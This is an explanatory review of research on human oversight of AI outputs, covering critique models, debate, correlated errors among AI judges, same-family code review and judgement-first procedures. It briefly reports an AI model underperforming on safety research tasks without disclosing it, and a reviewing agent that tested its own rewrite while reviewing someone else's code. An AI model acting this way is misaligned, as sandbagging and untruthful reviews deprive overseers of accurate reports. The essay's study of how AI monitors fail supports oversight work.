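Checking one sentence against the web is much easier than reviewing a loan file. The web contains many pages that Gemini did not write, and raters could run their own searches if the assistant's quotes seemed insufficient. The loan officer has only the forty documents, and a search tool that cannot read the sideways letter will not find it.

The accuracy figures also combine two kinds of mistake, approving a false sentence and rejecting a true one. Laws on human oversight are usually meant more to prevent the first. A rater who approved fewer false sentences but rejected more true ones could have the same score and be a better safeguard.

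The study measured accuracy against reference labels written by trained fact-checkers. If the assistant was right about a sentence and the fact-checkers were wrong, the study counted the assistant's answer as a mistake and credited any rater who repeated the fact-checkers' error. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and judged them very accurate, so this probably didn't distort the results much. Label errors will matter more as models become more accurate than the people who write the labels, and the researchers expect this to make studies like theirs harder to run.

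*Human-AI Complementarity* says that effective oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people and AI together to outperform either alone. That goes further than the Act. An overseer who stops a few dangerous outputs can reduce risk even if she also rejects enough good ones to lower average performance.

### Explanations and sources in other studies

Two studies from 2026 support the preference for evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible errors. One group had only the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, which a fixed formula had picked by comparing words.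 A third read the model's own explanation of its answer.

Both kinds of help saved time. People who saw the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as those who had the whole article, but people who read explanations accepted more of the wrong answers. This was a harsh test of explanations because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer. However, the model sometimes ignored the instruction and explained why an answer was wrong, and people still caught fewer errors with its help.

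The paragraphs came from short articles, and the formula found them by searching for words from the AI's answer. In a long file, that method could miss a document that contradicts the answer in different words. Irons and colleagues suggest going back to the full text for complex answers.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the source documents one click away. Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used the documents less when the screen also showed an explanation. In early trials, some people focused on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a time limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's prediction. Employers make a similar change when they measure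 reviewers by how quickly they clear the AI's drafts.

Verdicts with explanations can help reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 66 law students reviewed debt cases of about 55 pages each. Half of them saw an AI assistant's verdict on each legal requirement, a short explanation, and quotes that they could view highlighted on the original page. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the students without help and worked about a quarter faster. They caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, compared with 11 for the unaided students. They did slightly worse on defects in the debtor's address, by one case out of 19.

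The design of the task may explain the difference. The assistant checked a fixed list of requirements and flagged any for which it found too little evidence, so missing evidence appeared on the screen as a failure. A loan assistant built this way would have shown "proof of employment: not found", giving the officer a reason to look for the letter.

### Critiques written by models

Before these experiments, researchers had studied a different form of help, the critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model both to summarise texts and to point out flaws in summaries. People shown eight of its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When a summary's human author had planted a flaw to mislead readers, people found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

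Most of the model's critiques concerned something the summary had left out. Encouragingly, the model could find omissions even in summaries it had written itself, though only because it had the full text.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could sometimes recognise a poor answer without being able to describe the flaw. So even if a critic raises no objection, the reviewer can't be sure the draft is sound.

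Two years later OpenAI applied the method to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in programs written by ChatGPT. Experienced programmers who received its comments wrote more complete reviews than programmers working alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT's own. They improved on CriticGPT's reviews by removing some of the nonexistent bugs it had reported.

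The programmers often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Similarly, the British mammogram readers dismissed false marks more easily than they found cancers the tool had not marked. A person who edits an AI's list of problems can catch false alarms reasonably well but is much worse at noticing problems the list omits.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model, so it would be useful to know whether they overlooked the same bugs. The two main test sets could not show this, because neither could include a bug that ChatGPT made and everyone missed. One contained bugs that people had inserted on purpose, and the other contained only ChatGPT bugs that a person had already caught.

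In a further test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Other reviewers then looked at the answers in which it flagged a problem. In 24% of these, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw "flawless" answers without a critique rated only 6% that poorly. The critiques may have led some reviewers to rate more harshly, and the flagged answers may have been worse to begin with. Still, this is evidence that a critic closely related to the model it reviews can find mistakes that people miss.

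### Debates with a human judge

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Supporters of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer, right or wrong. A reviewer who reads only an AI system's argument for its own draft is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

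In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. Their advisers had the full story and could show them brief, verified quotes. With human advisers, many of them student debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. With GPT-4 as the adviser, debate did no better than consultancy.

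Even in debates between skilled humans, the adviser on the correct side had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the cases where judges went wrong. Two AI advisers that received the same incomplete loan file would both miss the letter, however well they argued.

Later AI debaters did better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The drop with consultancy was largest among people who started with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

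The newest of these experiments used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, and arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but people still chose the wrong one of two options more than 40% of the time. Consultancy had no significant effect.

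Combining several people's votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Weaker AI models acting as judges gained little in most settings.

These results seem to conflict with the DeepMind study, where raters who saw two opposing outputs scored no better than those with no help. But that study tested a limited form of debate. The two outputs did not respond to each other, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for both verdicts. Raters also had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help, and they may have skipped it. Because they could look up the facts themselves, they needed an advocate less than someone judging a story they were not allowed to read.

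### Experts and harder questions

Nearly all these studies relied on crowd workers or students. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts, who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, including 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. These results are only a rough guide to how well the experts would catch the AI's own errors.

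Rishub Jain, a lead author on the DeepMind study, then led a test of its approach on harder material, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. More than 420 people without special expertise answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time.

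Sending the model's doubtful cases to people raised the combined score to only 69.3%. The study was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably, so the true effect might be zero. The possible gain was also small, because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence scores could not be used to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, the scores were no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, though people did slightly better than the model on one of those tasks (83.3% to 81.7%). A hospital or bank that copied DeepMind's routing without checking the confidence scores on its own cases could send its reviewers the wrong files.

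The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. People gained 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. This suggests the help mostly let them adopt the model's correct answers and did little to help them catch its mistakes. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the DeepMind study's definition because people did no worse than when working alone.

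In another form of help, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered the easy ones, and left the doubtful ones to a person. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents, but lowered it by almost 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. It made no difference on the deception tasks. There, the model had written questions about the topic of the conversation it was supposed to assess, such as the gardening advice in it. None of them was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so a person could answer them all correctly without considering that.

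## Reviewing with a tool from the same model family

The studies of OpenAI's code critic and Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant left open whether an assistant overlooks the errors of a related system that it helps oversee. Other researchers have come closer to an answer by having language models judge one another and measuring how they treat each other's mistakes. These experiments test models rather than the people who rely on them, so the claim that a person using such a judge would miss the same errors is an inference that needs its own defence.

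### How to measure shared mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because good models agree whenever both are right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. They will match on 82% of questions by chance alone. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

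If the two models match on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept this form but changed what counts as agreement. Their measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas error consistency counts them as agreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that gives two answers 51% and 49% counts as close to one that gives them 49% and 51%. A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models of their accuracy would.

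If the assistant and the system give different wrong answers, the reviewer at least sees a conflict and has a reason to investigate. That warning is missing only when both make the same error.

Goel and colleagues then had nine open-weight models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers were used to score how similar the models were, and the judges marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice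 version and the small Qwen model only 41%.

Accuracy explains part of the 0.84 correlation, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve high marks. With the marked model's accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It stayed statistically significant for all nine judges, though generally weaker for the larger ones.

The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and family ties explain none of it if models from different developers can be treated as different families. The trend is a problem for the hope that better models will make better reviewers, since the errors that remain are the ones people find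 hardest to spot. But the data are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Judges that accept the answers they would have given

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler measure to more than 350 models. The measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard whose questions have four options, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

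When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, by roughly 7 percentage points on the second leaderboard and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often on these questions, even when they had different makers and designs. Some overlaps had no visible cause. For example, a Google model called text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. A bank that bought its loan system from one company and its assistant from the other would have wrongly believed it was getting an independent second opinion.

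Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. A judge used this way marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, often those from their own company most of all. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

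Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 200 errors and the judge would also have answered 100 of those questions wrong. If both choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 100, the judge misses 60 errors and objects to the other 140. In 40 of those objections the judge's own answer is also wrong, but the objection is still useful to a person who then looks at the evidence. This example favors the reviewer, because the judge in the study settled on its answer without reading the other model's argument, while a real assistant usually reads the draft first.

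### Self-preference

A model that judges its own work may also favour it for reasons unrelated to correctness, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 620 clinical questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Naming the models weakened the effect slightly, so hiding authorship would not remove it. When the judges scored the answers instead of ranking them, some gave their own answers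 lower scores than the other judges did.

AI judges' preference for their own text extends to text from other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no model judged its own text, yet judges' support for answers from their own family was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher than other families' support for the same answers. Familiarity may explain much of this. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and the family effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for predictability. They tested four families of older open-weight models.

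A model's preference for its own answers does less damage if those answers are better. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work which found that this self-preference is mostly legitimate, because models that write better answers are also better judges, but that it is harmful on items the judge gets wrong. Those are the items that matter to a human reviewer.

The size of the bias also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when judges only had to tick off requirements that a program could verify, though it was much milder than when they chose between two answers. Using a panel of several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong sign that leading models went easier on their own family. Bias in ranking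 answers also doesn't establish that a model will miss errors. The loan officer needs to know whether the assistant will notice an unread letter, and it could do so even if it prefers its own prose.

### How much another family helps

Buying the assistant from a different developer may reduce shared errors only slightly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that errors were nearly as correlated across model families as within them. On a mixture of easier tests, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.528 within a family and 0.459 across families. On a harder test, the averages were 0.402 and 0.380.

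Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got those right. Some of these failures may come from errors in the answer key or the marking, which would look the same in the data.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and by Claude and Gemini models. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

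A lower correlation does not necessarily mean that many fewer errors get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models assess the same factual claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then:

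P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

As in the escape formula, the first term is what independence would give and the second is the cost of failing together. Using models from different families cut ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of extracting the models' judgements, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. (Both methods read the judgement from a model's internal activity and not from its written answer. Written answers did worse overall.)

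An example with invented error rates shows why the gain is small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Switching to a model from another family, with ρ at 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the same family but choosing a model that accepts 15% of false claims lowers it to 8.1%. In the study, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they were related.

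Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But the method misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are both right.

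### Programs that fail together

Engineers had the same hope for independent second opinions long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This works well if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment in which 27 separately written programs often failed together. Programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program to decide from a set of radar points whether to authorise a launch in a simplified missile-defence task. Every version passed 200 trial cases and then ran on a million random ones. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few mistakes, particularly in the geometry.

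Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models, in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the trial cases, and 27 of those made no errors on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

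The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which the specification requires. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs from different agent systems made this mistake too. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent system and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different ones, so changing the system helped a little.

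Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three deciding by majority failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Two correct programs can outvote a third that is wrong, but the group fails when two of its programs make the same mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar result on 224 programming problems with twelve models, most of them small or now old. Groups of three programs written by different models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures had been independent, compared with 27% when one model wrote all three. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest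 values a problem allows, which ordinary testing is least likely to cover.

### When one family writes and reviews the code

Both repetitions tested models only as writers, but a model may recognise mistakes as a reviewer that it would make as a writer. *Broken by Default* (2026) found good evidence of this. It collected 89 programs with mathematically proven security flaws and asked the model that had written each one to review it for security. The models recognised 70 of the programs as vulnerable and missed the other 19 (21%).

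Software is the field where a single model family is most likely to handle every step. An agent writes a change, a second copy of the model reviews it, and a third summarises the change and the review for the engineer who has to approve it. The engineer may see a paragraph describing what the change does and a note that the review found no problems.

A reviewing tool from the same model family catches some kinds of error more reliably than others. *The Specification as Quality Gate* reports experiments in which Claude reviewed code written by a model of its own family. Claude found all five ordinary bugs in every run. Its detection rate for errors visible only to someone who knew the business the code served ranged from 0% to 100%, as did the rates of reviewers from other families. For example, one function used the wrong interpolation method to estimate a rate, and in all five reviews Claude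 commented on an assumption about sorting but declared the function correct.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, compared relatives and strangers directly. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, without running them, and returned a final version. The published counts give this breakdown:

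| Writer and reviewer | Wrong programs the writer produced | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT, reviewed by GPT | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT, reviewed by Claude | 33 | 26 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failures, which seems inconsistent with the idea that a model can't detect its own mistakes. Claude repaired a few more of them, but it was also the stronger programmer. On Claude's ten failures, GPT-5.5 did no better than Claude itself, and it broke 13 working programs. Ten failures is a small sample, and a reviewer that rewrites a program may succeed by luck on the second attempt without having found the bug.

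Combining reviews from the same model and a different one may work better than using either reviewer alone. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Reviews by a fresh session of the same model and by GPT-5.4 scored about equally well but found partly different errors. Together, one review from each model caught 56.7% of the errors, while two by the Claude model caught 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews. Because the errors were planted, the result gives only half of what the coincident-failure ratio requires.

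Even recent AI reviewers miss many convincing errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a recheck showed that 55 were wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted fewer than 45% at any setting. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of these approvals were defensible. Because the changes came from many different agents, the study measures how well the models review code, not the effect of reviewing work from the same model family.

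A model's review may also be poor for reasons other than a shared blind spot. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing this.

### What the approving engineer relies on

Engineers have reasons to rely on the AI review. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that developers handed review to agents more than any other supervisory task. Some looked at the code themselves only after several rounds of agent review, reasoning that "agents and humans catch different types of errors".

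That is a sensible division of labour if the engineer then reads the code. But according to research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers also take shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Agents also ask permission for individual steps, and after many requests people stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some of these steps, such as running a command or reading a password file, may never appear in the code. An engineer who skims the requests would miss these steps, even after reviewing the finished change carefully.

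*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers' oversight practices as ad hoc, still changing, and beginning as early as when they configure the agent and plan the work.

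None of these studies compared which bugs engineers missed when their AI reviewer was related to the model that wrote the code and when it was unrelated. The argument that engineers inherit a related reviewer's misses therefore combines two findings, that models often accept errors they would have made themselves and that people often follow a wrong assistant. The second is well supported in medicine, where doctors who saw a language model's wrong answers did worse on those questions than they had alone. Combining the findings is reasonable, but the size of the combined effect is unknown.

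Whether an AI reviewer helps depends on how much checking the engineer still does. Shen and colleagues count 16.7% of the Django changes that pass the usual tests as wrong, or 167 in 1,000. An AI reviewer that accepts 45% of those wrong changes lets through 75. If an engineer working alone would catch 60% of them, an invented figure, she would miss 67. If she approves whatever the AI accepts, she misses 75, slightly more than she would alone. If she still catches one in five of the 75, she misses only 60. But those 75 have already got past one reviewer, so they are probably harder than average to catch, and a "no problems found" note gives her less reason to look.

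### Tests, proofs and the specification

Models from different developers may still share training data. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. Public code contains many insecure examples, and a review tool trained on them may treat the same patterns as normal.

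Tests and proofs don't depend on whether the code looks familiar. A test runs the program and compares the result with an expected one, while a proof shows that the program has a stated property for every input. Either would have exposed the circle mistake in the missile program if someone had worked out the right answer for three points almost in a line.

If the model that misread the requirement also works out the expected answers for the tests, the tests won't catch the mistake. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites research in which models converged on the same incorrect reading of an ambiguous task, so tests written by another model might miss it too.

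A reviewer that can run code may still not test the code it was given. In an exploratory part of *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones, but it also rejected 18% of the correct ones. The logs recorded commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, the agent first replaced the program with its own version and ran only that version. It ran the original program unchanged only once.

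A proof is similarly limited, because it establishes only what somebody thought to state. In the interpolation example, the rate would still have been wrong even with a valid proof that the function applied the chosen method correctly. The error was in the choice of method, which an engineer could have checked only against the business rule the code was meant to follow.

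## Procedures for keeping a reviewer's judgement independent

Tests and proofs can only check an answer that somebody could state in advance. Nobody can do this for most loans, diagnoses and targets, so the check still depends on a person's judgement. Organisations can protect that judgement by controlling what the reviewer sees and when, and can measure how often it fails. Researchers have run several experiments in which reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The other proposals rest more on reasoning and on practice in other fields.

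### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) on 23 September 2025. It offers practical advice and does not interpret the law. EDPS describes twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers wrong or too optimistic, and illustrates them with real cases. These six matter most for assisted review:

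| Assumption | Case that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a British health service, failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending |
| Reviewers have a workable way to override | Polish job advisers could change an algorithm's classification of unemployed people, but had too much work and some managers forbade it |
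| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation |
| Reviewers can make up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge unsafe cancer treatments that IBM's Watson recommended |
| Reviewers want what their role requires | Australian officials sent out automated welfare debt notices without proper review, because their targets rewarded volume |

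EDPS concludes that organisations should presume a decision is automated if their staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Reviewers need enough time, training that includes examples of the system failing, and freedom to override it without fear for their jobs. Independence from the software may not be enough, though. In field experiments cited by EDPS, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests first.

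The EDPS's advice that systems give reviewers confidence scores is doubtful. In Google DeepMind's experiments, people who saw a verdict with a confidence score did worse on cases the AI got wrong than people working alone.

A more promising idea is "institutionalised distrust", which EDPS adopts from the legal scholar Johann Laux. Organisations would design oversight assuming that reviewers can be mistaken or biased. They would also disclose whether the oversight relies on AI and, if so, which data and methods it uses. The loan applicant would then learn that the officer had read an AI summary. EDPS also calls for easy ways for affected people to report errors, which would help an applicant who knows that the employer's letter was in the file.

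### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In judgement-first review, the reviewer examines the evidence and enters an answer before the software shows the AI's. She may then change her answer, but both versions stay on record. EDPS suggests this for work that isn't urgent, partly because comparing the two answers helps reveal automation bias.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, so, like the loan software, it erred by overlooking something.

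Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. They answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient to replace.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
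|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled participants' accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, without lowering their overall score, but people who never saw the AI still did far better on those meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show that judging first works better than a 30-second delay. Participants who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so an employer who chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

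Experts may react differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rarely revised an answer. They took no longer than the radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start. The latter gained only slightly in accuracy, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also accepted its errors.

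Judging first therefore protected the radiologists' independence, but they also ignored good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion than radiologists who had seen its answer from the start. A hospital that adopts this procedure could require a second opinion when the radiologist and the AI disagree.

Results from newer studies with language models are more mixed. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists diagnosed cases of hormonal disease and then saw a model's suggestions. Their final answers correlated more closely with the model's (0.72 to 0.88) than those of six doctors who had its suggestions from the start (0.29 to 0.75). Both groups reached similar accuracy. The groups were very small and half of the second group were trainees, so when the doctors saw the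 suggestions may not explain the difference. But the result suggests that people can record an independent judgement and then abandon it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The paper does not report how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes, so it provides little evidence about oversight.

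The study did find a problem with the AI's own independence. Doctors who answered before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the chat, and the model was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. All three of the doctor's diagnoses still appeared in the model's "independent" analysis in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model had not seen a doctor's answers.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in simulations with 21 configurations of eight models. When the models were given reasoning from a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis, they were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to list it themselves. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for the best configurations of Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. So the software should hide the reviewer's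 first judgement from the assistant, as well as the assistant's from the reviewer. Otherwise the assistant may repeat the reviewer's mistake, and she may take that as confirmation.

Cognitive forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three cognitive forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

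The main drawback is the time this takes, which is easy to miss in these studies because a doctor can read a short case or an X-ray in minutes. The loan officer would have to go through forty documents before seeing the draft, and the summary would then save her almost no time. If she read the summary first and then recorded a judgement, she would satisfy the procedure on paper, but her judgement would not be independent. A quicker version is for her to search the original file for evidence on one decisive question, such as whether the applicant has a steady income, and then commit to an answer on it.

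Repeating all of the AI's work can also wear reviewers down. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### A second reviewer without AI

An organisation can have a colleague repeat a random sample of cases without AI, instead of making every reviewer work alone first. The colleague gets the original documents but not the draft, the summary or the first reviewer's decision. For important decisions, EDPS recommends a version of this in which two people assess a case in parallel without knowing each other's answers. It contrasts this with having the second person check the first person's decision, which suits slower work but can carry over the first person's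 bias.

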